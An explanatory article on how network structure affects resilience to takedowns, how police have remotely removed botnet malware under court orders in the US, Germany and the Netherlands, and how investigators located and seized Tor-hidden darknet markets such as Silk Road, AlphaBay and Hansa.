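Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 links. In one, most members had close to the average of four links. In the other, called scale-free, most had fewer than four and a small number had very many. Removing the 5 percent of members with the most links from the scale-free network doubled the average path between those that remained, while removing 5 percent at random did not lengthen it.

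In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived a formula for the fraction of members that must be removed at random to break up a network. The formula assumes that the links are random apart from how many each member has.

Suppose a message travels along a randomly chosen link. It will probably arrive at a member with more links than average, because a member with 500 links is at the end of 500 of them and a member with three is at the end of only three. On average, the member it reaches has κ links, where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. The message arrived by one of these links, so κ − 1 lead onward. If a takedown removes a fraction p of the members at random, only 1 − p of the onward links still lead to anyone. The message can keep spreading as long as more than one onward link survives at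 each step, on average. The network therefore breaks up when (1 − p)(κ − 1) falls to 1, which gives a critical fraction of

p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

If every pair of members in a network is equally likely to be linked and the mean degree is 10, the mean squared degree is 110. The ratio of the second to the first, κ, is therefore 11, and a takedown has to remove 90 percent of the members to break up the network.

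A network of 100,000 members might have 1,000 super-peers with 500 links each and 99,000 other members with three links each. The mean degree is 7.97 and the mean squared degree is about 2,509, so their ratio, κ, is about 315. Random removal has to take out about 99.7 percent of the members to break up this network, because even a few surviving super-peers can keep part of it connected.

That percentage overstates how sturdy the second network is. The table uses the same assumptions to show how many of the remaining members are still in the largest connected part as more are removed at random.

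| Members removed at random | Network with a mean degree of 10 | Network with super-peers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 38% |
| 90% | Almost none | 20% |

When 80 percent of the members are gone, about half of the surviving ordinary members in the second network have lost all three of their links. The network has not broken up, but it is no longer much use to them. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes an alternative measure that captures this kind of decline by adding up the size of the largest connected part over the whole removal.

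### Removing the best-connected members

Removing all 1,000 super-peers, by contrast, breaks up the second network. They account for 500,000 of its 797,000 link ends, or 63 percent, so after the takedown each of an ordinary member's links has only a 37 percent chance of leading to a remaining member. A message that reaches an ordinary member has two onward links, and an average of about 0.75 of these still work. Because that is less than one, messages die out, and the average remaining member can reach only about four others.

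Removing the best-connected 1 percent of members therefore breaks up the network as effectively as removing 99.7 percent at random. This calculation method comes from *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), in which Cohen, Erez and colleagues found that scale-free networks were highly sensitive to the loss of a small fraction of their best-connected members. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* argued that they had seriously overestimated how much damage such networks could withstand, because they had treated each member's number of connections as a continuous quantity rather than a whole number.

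But the takedown has to find almost all of the super-peers. The same calculation shows what happens if it misses some.

| Super-peers removed, out of 1,000 | Ordinary members still in the largest connected part |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 900 | 47% |
| 990 | 7% |
| 1,000 | Almost none |

A takedown that finds 90 percent of the super-peers leaves nearly half of the ordinary members connected. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports that in a model of the internet, missing only the best-connected member made an attack much less effective. Still, even a little knowledge of which members are highly connected greatly reduces the number that an attacker has to remove, according to *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*.

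### Measurements of Gnutella

In *A Measurement Study of Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Systems*, Saroiu, Gummadi and Gribble mapped a connected section of the Gnutella file-sharing network, made up of 1,771 computers, on February 16, 2001. They then simulated removing computers from the map. After they removed about 30 percent at random, 1,106 of the roughly 1,300 that remained were still connected. When they instead removed the 63 best-connected computers, less than 4 percent of the total, the map split into many pieces.

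Gnutella changed soon afterward. In December 2001, Singla and Rohrs, who both worked for the company behind LimeWire, proposed adding super-peers to reduce the traffic that ordinary members had to handle (*Another Step Towards Gnutella Scalability*). By 2004, most Gnutella programs used this design.

Stutzbach, Rejaie and Sen, in *Characterizing Unstructured Overlay Topologies in Modern P2P File-Sharing Systems* (2005), mapped the new network and got a very different result. On September 27, 2004, they found 725,120 computers, of which 110,208 were in the upper layer, nearly all of them super-peers. They evidently ran their removal tests on that layer alone. When they removed 85 percent of it at random, 90 percent of the remaining computers were still connected, and when they instead removed the best-connected half, 75 percent of the rest were.

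The new network was hard to break because its super-peers had similar numbers of links. The two most popular programs, LimeWire and BearShare, both tried to keep about 30 links to other super-peers, so no small group's removal would do most of the damage. The links Stutzbach and colleagues recorded average 22 per super-peer. In a randomly wired network with that average, κ is at least 22, which puts the threshold for random removal at 95 percent or higher. Their test at 85 percent is consistent with that.

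The 2001 network may never have been as fragile as it looked. Earlier researchers had concluded that Gnutella was scale-free, but Stutzbach and colleagues showed that a slow survey could falsely produce this pattern. If a survey takes hours, a computer that stays online throughout appears to be linked to many short-lived neighbors that were never all online at the same time. Saroiu and colleagues took only about two minutes per survey but missed some computers and links. Stutzbach and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from these gaps and how much from changes in Gnutella.

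They also found that the number of links can be a poor guide to a computer's importance. About 20 super-peers with neighboring internet addresses had between 2,500 and 3,500 links each but passed on no traffic. A takedown that started with the best-connected computers would have removed these first without disrupting the network's traffic.

### What this means for botnets

In 2007, Dagon, Gu and colleagues used network theory to classify botnets by structure and measure how useful each structure would be to an operator who wanted, for example, to send spam or flood a website with traffic. In their models, targeted removal was particularly effective against scale-free botnets. Operators could make such a botnet more robust, but the researchers found no way to do so without reducing its transitivity, the tendency of a member's neighbors to be linked to each other.

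Those results depend on the botnet being scale-free. The Gnutella measurements show that a large peer-to-peer network doesn't have to be scale-free if its software gives every member a similar target number of links. A botnet's operator could write the same rule into malware, but infected computers behind firewalls would still depend on the minority that are publicly reachable, as most of Sality's infected computers did.

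Gnutella had the same weakness in its layer of super-peers. Most ordinary members were linked to three super-peers or fewer and not to each other. Removing all the super-peers, about 15 percent of the computers, would have disconnected all the rest, at least until some of them became super-peers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a fixed network, but peer-to-peer programs replace links that fail. In *Self-Repairing Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Csárdi, Young and colleagues (2004) simulated a continuous attack on a network's best-connected members and tested three simple repair rules. A rule based on the neighbors of each member's neighbors kept a large part of the network connected throughout.

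Gnutella constantly repaired itself as people went offline. The median session in 2001 lasted about an hour, according to Saroiu and colleagues. In a longer 2008 version of their study, Stutzbach and colleagues found that about half the links in the upper layer disappeared within 100 minutes. Some 30 percent of all links in that layer disappeared because a computer left, and 20 percent because the software dropped them. New links replaced them, and the super-peers that stayed online longest became increasingly connected to one another, forming a stable core that held the network together while other computers came and went.

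A takedown therefore has to remove members faster than the network can replace them. Removing 63 computers in a minute might have broken up the 2001 network for a while, but removing one a day would have had no noticeable effect beyond the normal turnover.

In another respect, the formula underestimates the damage. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2001 that paths become much longer as a network approaches the breaking point. The typical path grows with the logarithm of the number of members in a well-connected network, but with the square root near the breaking point. For 10,000 members, that could mean paths of around 100 steps instead of four or five. Gnutella usually limited queries to seven steps, so many searches would have failed while the network was still in one piece.

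The pieces of a broken-up network can still do harm. Five Gnutella users cut off from everyone else could still copy each other's files. A fragmented botnet's malware keeps running, and an operator can still send orders to each fragment if they know the address of one reachable computer in it.

### Why record companies couldn't remove the super-peers

Gnutella depended on a minority of its computers, called super-peers, so disabling them should have damaged the network. The record companies could have found them, since Stutzbach and colleagues could map a network of a million members in about seven minutes with six ordinary computers. But the super-peers belonged to private individuals, and the record companies had no right to disable them.

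In *Introduction of the P2P Piracy Prevention Act*, Howard Berman (2002), a California congressman, told the House that it might be impossible to shut down a truly decentralized network without removing the software from every user's computer. He also said that technical countermeasures by copyright owners might be illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and under other laws. Breaking into someone's computer or flooding it with traffic risked violating the Act, and Berman wanted to change this.

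His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5211* (2002), would have protected copyright owners from liability for blocking or disrupting the unauthorized sharing of their works on public peer-to-peer networks. They would have had to tell the Department of Justice at least seven days ahead which technologies they planned to use. The bill would not have let them delete or alter files on anyone's computer, cause more than $50 of damage to a file sharer's property each time, or cause any financial loss to people who weren't sharing files.

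Even this bill might not have covered an attack on a super-peer. A typical super-peer handled searches for 30 or more ordinary members, so disabling it would also have made it harder to find files that the record company didn't own. The bill allowed such side effects only if they were reasonably necessary to stop the infringement. Berman said the networks "must be cleaned up, not cleared out." Congress never passed the bill.

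Record companies could legally sue the owners of the super-peers, but Berman had warned that the cost of suing users on a large scale would be "staggering." The industry pursued about 35,000 people over five years. To remove the best-connected half of Gnutella's upper layer in September 2004, it would have had to stop about 55,000 people at almost the same time, and three-quarters of the remaining half would still have been connected. As the Shareaza Wiki's *Leaf Mode and Ultrapeer Mode* explains, Gnutella programs chose super-peers automatically, as FastTrack's did, so an ordinary member with a fast connection and a reachable address could replace one that was removed.

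## May police delete malware from computers they do not own?

Congress never let record companies interfere with file sharers' computers. But police forces have removed malware from computers in botnets, usually under court orders the owners did not know about.

Remote removal uses the malware's own channel for orders, so police rarely have to break into each computer. It has three steps:

1. Police take over the channel that delivers the orders, for example by seizing a command server or its domain name.
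2. They wait for infected computers to connect, including those behind firewalls.
3. They reply with a command that the malware already understands, such as "stop" or "uninstall," or with their own program, which the malware installs as an update.

The last step fails if the malware checks that orders come from its operator. Coreflood, a botnet that American authorities switched off in 2011, was too old to have this check, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). Sality and Conficker had it.

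### Coreflood: stopping without deleting

In April 2011, prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil suit against 13 unknown people accused of running Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The court let prosecutors seize 29 domain names and send infected computers a command to stop the malware, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. The suit relied on federal laws that allow injunctions against continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017) cited the same laws against Pyotr Levashov, the operator of the Kelihos botnet.

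The Coreflood order was narrow. The US government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) explains that the replacement server sent the stop command only to computers in the United States. Coreflood ran again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. The FBI planned to uninstall the malware only for owners who gave written consent.

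Within ten days, contacts from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad. Nobody had sent the stop command to computers abroad, so most of the American decline probably had other causes. Coreflood could no longer update itself once police controlled its servers, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up with the latest version. The FBI and internet providers were also warning victims, and had reached more of them in the United States.

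The stop command gave some owners time to respond. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate without data leaking from all the infected machines.

### One warrant for the whole country

Investigators could also ask for a search warrant, but Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge approve searches only within the judge's own district. The US Department of Justice said agents might have had to apply to as many as 94 courts for a nationwide botnet. In 2013 a judge refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location it didn't know, partly because of this limit. The department proposed changing the rule five months later, according to *A Warrant to Hack* (Lerner, 2016).

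The change took effect on December 1, 2016. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes two situations in which one judge can now approve remote searches in any district. In the first, someone has used technology to conceal where a computer is. The second provision, written with botnets in mind, applies when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the people affected.

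The amended rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but doesn't mention deleting anything. The US Department of Justice's *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*, a blog post defending the change, argued that removing botnet malware from a victim's computer could count as a search or seizure under the Constitution. On that view, a warrant could authorize the removal. The department also said the amendment settled only which court to ask for a warrant, and left judges to decide whether a particular operation was lawful.

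In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant from a court in Houston to delete malicious files from hundreds of American servers without asking the owners first. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, and left behind web shells, small programs that let them back in. The FBI copied the web shells before deleting them and tried to notify the owners afterward. Ten years earlier, it had planned to remove the Coreflood malware only from the computers of owners who signed a form allowing it.

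### Emotet in Germany and the Netherlands

Emotet spread through spam and installed other malware, including ransomware. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

Police in several countries took control of the Emotet botnet on January 26, 2021. They replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file they had written, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file made those computers connect to police servers instead of the operators'. It also contained a timer to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on April 25, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

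When the timer ran out, the file stopped Emotet and prevented it from restarting. It left the original program quarantined on the computer, according to *Gefangen im Netz* (2022) by Linda Bertram, a prosecutor in the Frankfurt office that ran the German investigation. The three-month wait gave national response teams time to warn owners, who could then look for anything else Emotet had installed.

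Since March 2019, the Dutch Computer Crime Act III has let police hack into a suspect's computer with a judge's approval and make data on it inaccessible. Some of Emotet's main servers were in the Netherlands, and the Dutch police put their file on them. The law clearly covers a command server, but it applies less clearly to a victim's computer, because the victim isn't a suspect.

Germany had no comparable law. Its prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined the ordinary power to seize evidence with technical measures. The order also covered systems that police discovered later. The prosecutors also relied on implied powers, which allow steps that the law doesn't list but that are needed to carry out the steps it does list. *Emotet-Takedown*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, called the takedown a great success but argued that the federal criminal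 police, the BKA, had probably exceeded their powers.

Germany has since passed a law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the draft that the government introduced in June, gave the BKA and the Federal Police power to read, delete or change data connected with an attack. Under the draft's rules for the Federal Police:

- They could act without the owner's knowledge, even if this unavoidably affected other people.
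- They would need a court order to enter a private system without consent if doing so made it possible to collect data. In an emergency they could act first, but a court would have to confirm the order within three days.
- They would have to reverse their changes afterward where that was technically possible and didn't defeat the purpose.

Under this draft, the need for a judge depends on whether police could collect data, not on whether they delete anything. Parliament's lower house passed the law on November 12, 2026 (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026), and the upper house has also approved it (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

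Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot began downloading a new version of it. Emotet had often installed TrickBot, and police had designed their file to leave other malware alone. Taking the old botnet away from its operators did not prevent someone from using a different botnet to start a new one.

### Qakbot, PlugX and Gootloader

American authorities used the same approach on a larger scale against Qakbot, which gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers, which told infected computers to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. A computer had to connect to the FBI's servers to get the uninstaller, so these figures don't show how many were cleaned. By December, Microsoft was seeing new emails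 that spread Qakbot.

PlugX is spying malware, and American prosecutors linked the version described here to hackers working for the Chinese government. It spread through USB drives and kept contacting a server address that its operators had abandoned. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have tried to remove it from computers around the world, but it left the decision to each country's authorities. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants for American computers, and in January 2025 it announced that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them.

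Gootloader spread through hacked websites, many running the publishing software WordPress. Its operators pushed these sites up the search results and infected the computers of people who downloaded files from them. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced on November 12 that authorities had removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Since 2018, Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers, and ransomware attacks that used it had cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

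The Dutch police reported larger numbers for the same operation in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), which says that they and their foreign partners cleaned 681 websites and seized 218 domain names. The two counts may be compatible, because one server can host many websites. Neither is a count of cleaned personal computers. Shadowserver worked with internet providers and response teams to find infected systems and notify their owners.

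The operation was part of a wider round of Operation Endgame, in which nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domain names, as Otto reported. Most of the other servers were used for CastleRAT, which controls computers remotely, and StealC, which steals passwords.

| Botnet | What the authorities did | Reported scale | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Sent a stop command | Nearly 90% fewer contacts in the US | The malware, unless the owner agreed to removal |
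| Emotet, 2021 | Sent their own update | 1.6 million computers identified | Emotet in quarantine, and other malware |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Sent an uninstaller | Over 700,000 computers identified | Other malware |
| PlugX, 2025 | Sent a built-in delete command | About 4,258 US computers cleaned | Copies on USB drives |
| Gootloader, 2026 | Cleaned hacked websites | 681 websites cleaned | Infected personal computers |

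### Objections to remote removal

One objection to police deleting malware is that owners don't get to decide what happens to their own computers. The US Department of Justice replied that the law already lets police search property belonging to an innocent victim, and that it would be "strange if the law forbade searching the scene of a crime." Asking every owner is also impractical when a botnet has hundreds of thousands of computers and police know only their internet addresses. But police at a crime scene don't usually remove things before the owner knows there has been a crime. A company may also want to keep the malware as evidence of what the hackers did, which is a reason to quarantine it rather than delete it.

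The department also pointed out that people can challenge a warrant after police have carried it out, for example if prosecutors use the evidence in court. That is a weak protection for botnet victims, because nobody is prosecuting them. The Coreflood defendants didn't appear in court to contest the order either.

Removal could also damage a computer. The department admitted that no operation is free of this risk, but said it tests its tools beforehand and has to weigh possible harm against the harm the criminals are already doing. It tested the PlugX delete command before using it. The operations in the table are not known to have caused serious damage, although an owner who doesn't know about a removal might not connect it with a later fault.

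The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the new Rule 41 would let American police search computers abroad without going through the treaties that countries use to request each other's help (CDT 2016). It also argued that a warrant covering so many computers could not describe each place to be searched, which the Constitution requires it to do. The Justice Department replied that the change didn't alter constitutional requirements, but that reply doesn't address how a foreign government might view the search.

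European police put a file to disable Emotet on servers in their own countries, knowing that computers in the United States would download it. The American government was unlikely to object, since the FBI was a partner in the operation. The PlugX operation was more cautious because each government decided whether to remove the malware from computers in its own country, but the malware kept running wherever a government did nothing.

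Removing malware doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. The FBI's operation on Exchange servers left the flaws in the software, so hackers could have returned to any server that its owner hadn't updated. In an action against SocGholish, malware that also spread through hacked WordPress sites, the Dutch police removed both the malware and the vulnerabilities from infected sites, according to Operation Endgame. This protects owners better, but it means changing their legitimate software, with a greater risk of breaking something. The police still had to ask owners to change their passwords.

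### Microsoft and No-IP

The best-known case of harm to ordinary users came from a domain seizure rather than the remote removal of malware. No-IP is an American company that provides names for computers whose internet addresses keep changing. People use it to reach home servers and security cameras, but criminals also used it to control infected computers. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 of No-IP's domain names.

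Microsoft had identified over 18,000 malicious names under those domains and planned to block only those. But many legitimate names also stopped working, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. No-IP said 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers lost service. If that is right, more than 200 names lost service for each one Microsoft had meant to block.

The judge had heard only from Microsoft, because a warning could have given the criminals time to move. No-IP therefore had no chance to explain how many people relied on its domains. It said it would have blocked the malicious names itself if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft returned the domains within days. The companies settled in July, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

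### Private companies without a published order

Microsoft at least had a court order that No-IP could read and contest. CrowdStrike and its partners published no court order for their action against Glassworm, and reporters asked what legal authority the action had.

A company can take some steps without a court order. Google can delete calendar events that break its rules, and anyone can register an unused domain name and record which computers connect to it. Changing something on those computers is harder to justify. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized police work, but it has no general exception for a company that breaks into a computer to help the owner.

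One solution is for companies to work under police or court authority. In the Emotet case, Bertram says, German authorities appointed private specialists as experts in the investigation. CrowdStrike carried out the Sality operation with the FBI and the US Department of Justice. Emptying victims' peer lists still changes their computers, though less than deleting the malware would.

CrowdStrike may have had similar backing for Glassworm, possibly under an order that remains secret. Prosecutors filed their 2017 request against Levashov under seal so he wouldn't learn of it in advance. Secrecy is easier to defend before an operation than months afterward, when the botnet's operators already know about it. Glassworm's victims have no public document like the Coreflood filing, which specified which computers had received a command and what the command did. That filing even included figures showing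 that infections had fallen sharply in countries where the command was never sent.

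## How did police find and seize markets hidden by Tor?

Analysts can usually find a botnet's command servers by taking the malware apart. A darknet market's customers know only its onion address, which doesn't reveal where the server is. Police have still found the servers and operators of many markets, mostly through mistakes the operators made outside Tor.

### What the operator controls

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road in early 2011. By October 2013, sellers had sold about $183 million worth of illegal drugs on it, according to *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), the appeals court's opinion in his case. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that prosecutors said Ulbricht maintained the servers and the code, decided what sellers could offer, managed a small staff and alone controlled the profits. The market also held buyers' money in escrow and kept the ratings that showed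 which sellers were reliable.

A single staff account on Silk Road gave its user a lot of power over everyone else. In January 2013, someone used the account of Curtis Green, an administrator, to reset sellers' passwords and take $350,000 in bitcoin. American prosecutors later accused Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent investigating the market, of the theft. Bridges and Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent, both pleaded guilty to crimes committed during the investigation.

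### The forum posts that exposed Ulbricht

On January 27, 2011, someone using the name "altoid" wrote on Shroomery, a forum about psychedelic mushrooms, that he had found a new website called Silk Road. Two days later he promoted it on a Bitcoin forum, according to The Daily Dot. Later that year he advertised on the Bitcoin forum for an "IT pro" and gave a Gmail address that contained Ulbricht's full name. Gary Alford, a tax investigator, found the posts in 2013 by searching Google for the earliest mentions of Silk Road.

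Customs officers also intercepted fake identity documents with Ulbricht's photograph, addressed to his home. He had briefly used his real name on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and posted code there that appeared in modified form on Silk Road, according to Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read*.

### The disputed discovery of the Iceland server

*Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), a sworn statement by the agent who led the case, gives the FBI's official account of how it found Silk Road's server. Tarbell wrote that in early June 2013 he and a colleague typed entries into Silk Road's login page and examined the data that came back. Some of the data contained an internet address that didn't belong to any known Tor relay. When Tarbell entered that address in an ordinary browser, he saw Silk Road's CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that visitors had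 to type to prove they were human.

The address led to a data center in Iceland. Icelandic police secretly copied the server on July 23 and gave the FBI the copy, which included sales records, private messages and the website's code. The code contained the address of a backup server, which led the FBI to another backup.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, told Krebs on Security (2014) that the server's files contradicted this account. Silk Road used two servers, one in Germany that received visitors through Tor and one in Iceland that held the data. According to a settings file last changed on June 6, the Icelandic server would send the CAPTCHA only to the German one. The logs showed that the FBI had contacted the Icelandic server directly on June 11 and reached a database management page instead of the CAPTCHA.

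Tarbell's declaration gives no exact day for the visit, and part of this objection would not apply if it took place before June 6. But the FBI had kept no records of its visits. A security blogger at Errata Security (2014) thought Tarbell was lying and suggested that the National Security Agency might have supplied the address, though no public evidence has established this.

The court never decided who was right. The government argued that even hacking the server would have been lawful because it was foreign property hosting a criminal website, according to emptywheel's *A remarkable date for the virgin birth of the Silk Road investigation* (2014). Judge Katherine Forrest refused to exclude the evidence because Ulbricht hadn't established a privacy interest in the server, according to West's legal commentary.

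Some kind of leak is plausible, since Ulbricht wrote in his log that he had exposed a server's address several times that spring. But the leak Tarbell described is much harder to reconcile with the files.

### The arrest in the library

By September 2013, investigators were comparing the times when Ulbricht was online at home with the times when Silk Road's operator, "Dread Pirate Roberts," was active. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Homeland Security agent, had also taken over the account of a Silk Road support worker called Cirrus, with the worker's cooperation, and could use the private staff chat.

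On October 1, agents watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco. Dread Pirate Roberts came online a few minutes later. Der-Yeghiayan asked him to look at some flagged messages, which required him to log in to the market as its operator. Other agents then arrested Ulbricht and took his laptop before he could close it, which would have locked its encrypted disk.

The staff chat was still open on Ulbricht's laptop. The laptop also held the private key that Dread Pirate Roberts used to sign his posts, thousands of pages of conversations with staff, and a journal describing how Ulbricht had built the site. Investigators found about $18 million in bitcoin there and traced 89 percent of it to Silk Road's servers. They could do this because bitcoin transactions are public and they had both the laptop and the servers.

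A jury convicted Ulbricht in February 2015, and Forrest sentenced him to life in prison. President Donald Trump pardoned him on January 21, 2025, freeing him after more than 11 years in custody. The pardon didn't restore the market or return its users' money.

### Operation Onymous and the attack on Tor

When Silk Road 2.0 opened in November 2013, an undercover agent was already on its support staff. A year later the FBI arrested its alleged operator, Blake Benthall, who had rented a server using an email address that contained his name.

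The arrest was part of Operation Onymous, in which police in 17 countries arrested 17 people and seized sites on November 5 and 6, 2014. Europol later put the number of distinct sites at 27. Early announcements gave a figure of more than 400 because they counted onion addresses, many of which led to the same site. The seized sites included several drug markets, such as Blue Sky, which *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) records as closed by a raid. Two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed online.

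Undercover work and careless email could explain one market, but police didn't explain how they had located so many servers at once. Suspicion fell on an attack that the Tor Project had discovered that July. Someone had run a group of relays from late January to early July 2014 that worked together to identify people using onion services:

1. An onion service uploaded its signed notice to a directory relay that belonged to the attackers.
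2. The attackers' directory relay hid a signal in its reply, which traveled back along the chain of relays toward the server.
3. If the first relay in that chain also belonged to the attackers, it could read the signal. That relay already knew the server's internet address, so the attackers could connect the address to the onion service.

The same method could identify visitors who requested the notice. It depended on a computer happening to choose one of the attackers' relays as its first, but the attackers had many chances over five months.

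Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had planned a conference talk that summer about identifying Tor users but canceled it. In February 2016 a federal judge wrote that the institute had identified the internet address of Brian Farrell, a Silk Road 2.0 staff member, during research funded by the US Department of Defense. Investigators had obtained the results with a subpoena.

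Research on Tor helped police in at least one case connected with Onymous, but nobody has shown that it exposed all 27 sites. Hosting companies, poorly written websites and payments could have exposed some of them, and the Tor Project had fixed the flaw that the research exploited months before the raids. An operator can fix a market's own security mistakes, but a weakness in Tor affects every onion service, so estimates of how many markets police could find again depend on how these sites were exposed.

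### AlphaBay and its welcome email

AlphaBay opened in 2014 and became far larger than Silk Road. One of its staff members said it had more than 200,000 users and 40,000 sellers, according to the DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017).

AlphaBay's founder, a Canadian named Alexandre Cazes, had left his personal email address, Pimp_Alex_91@hotmail.com, in the welcome emails to new members. International Business Times' *AlphaBay Shut Down* reported that the address also appeared in the forum's password-recovery emails. Canadian authorities found that the Hotmail account was registered in Cazes's name. He had reused other names from AlphaBay elsewhere on the internet, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, even though a guide for AlphaBay's users explained how to stay anonymous.

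On July 5, 2017, Thai police drove a car into the gate of Cazes's home in Bangkok to draw him outside, then arrested him. His laptop was unlocked and logged in to AlphaBay as an administrator. He died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide.

### How Dutch police ran Hansa

By then Dutch police were already running Hansa, another large market. Wired's *Operation Bayonet* describes how they found it. A security company told them about a server, reachable without Tor, where Hansa's administrators tested new code. That server led police to two servers in Germany, one of which held old chat logs with the real names of the two administrators, who also lived in Germany. The administrators then moved the site, but police traced a bitcoin payment to its new hosting company in Lithuania.

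On June 20, 2017, German police arrested Hansa's two administrators. Dutch police moved the market to servers in the Netherlands, kept it open, and answered customers' complaints in the administrators' place. When AlphaBay went offline on July 5, the FBI said nothing, and many users assumed AlphaBay's staff had stolen their money. According to TNO's *Dark Web Solutions*, some went to Hansa, as the FBI and Dutch police had expected when they planned the operations in sequence. Tripwire's *FBI, Europol, Others Shut AlphaBay, Hansa Dark Web Markets* reported an eightfold increase in Hansa's membership. So many people tried to join that police had to suspend registrations temporarily.

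Control of the website let police collect information that a seized server alone would not have contained.

| What police changed | What they obtained |
|---|---|
| The site stored passwords in readable form | Passwords that some sellers also used on other markets |
| It copied messages before encrypting them | Buyers' delivery addresses |
| It kept location data in sellers' photos, and police deleted the old photos so that sellers would upload them again | Locations linked to more than 50 sellers |
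| It offered sellers a backup file that contacted a police server when opened | Internet addresses of 64 sellers |

Police closed Hansa on July 20 and made the operation public. They had monitored more than 50,000 transactions, according to DutchNews.nl (2017). They gave Europol the addresses of about 10,000 buyers abroad, and gave postal services and couriers more than 500 Dutch addresses so that those companies could stop deliveries. Dutch and American officers were still using the data to visit suspected buyers the following February, the DEA (2018) reported.

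Drugs kept reaching buyers during the operation. Hansa was taking about 1,000 orders a day, most of them for drugs, and police could intercept only some of the packages. They banned sales of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts, but let other sales continue. They had judicial authorization, and the market would presumably have kept operating if they had left it alone, but they could also have closed it on the first day instead of letting it run for a month.

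The deception also gave users reason to distrust the next market they joined, and researchers have tried to measure how much this distrust reduced trade.

### Hydra and Archetyp

Hydra, a Russian-language market that opened in 2015, depended less on the mail than Western markets did. Sellers hid drugs in parks and other public places, and buyers received the location after paying. German police began investigating in the summer of 2021 after a tip that Hydra's servers might be in Germany. They seized the servers on April 5, 2022, when the market had about 17 million customer accounts. They also seized bitcoin worth €23 million, according to *International police dark web monopoly market bust*, but announced no arrests. In December 2024, a Russian court sentenced a man it called Hydra's organizer to life in prison.

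The drug market Archetyp lasted more than five years. It had about 3,200 sellers and over 600,000 users, and drugs worth at least €250 million were traded on it, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). Investigators spent years tracing payments, examining seized data and mapping the market's servers, according to Drink and Drugs News' *‘Longest standing’ dark web drug market shut down by police*. In June 2025, police took down the servers in the Netherlands and arrested the suspected operator, a German known as ASNT, at his home in Barcelona. German prosecutors charged him in August 2026 and put the market's turnover at €330 million, according to ntv's *31-Jähriger soll mit Drogen-Plattform Hunderte Millionen Euro umgesetzt haben* (2026).

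Abacus, then the largest Western market that accepted bitcoin, went offline a few weeks after Archetyp closed. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* concluded that Abacus's operators had probably taken their users' money and disappeared. But TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, couldn't rule out that police had secretly seized the market, as they had seized Hansa.

### Pursuing people after a market closes

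The largest darknet operation announced in 2026, Operation TorNado, targeted buyers and sellers. It ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and led to 354 arrests and the seizure of more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). Lahousse (2026) reported in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* that investigators looked for people who had used five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp. They also pursued people who traded through forums, single-seller shops and messaging apps.

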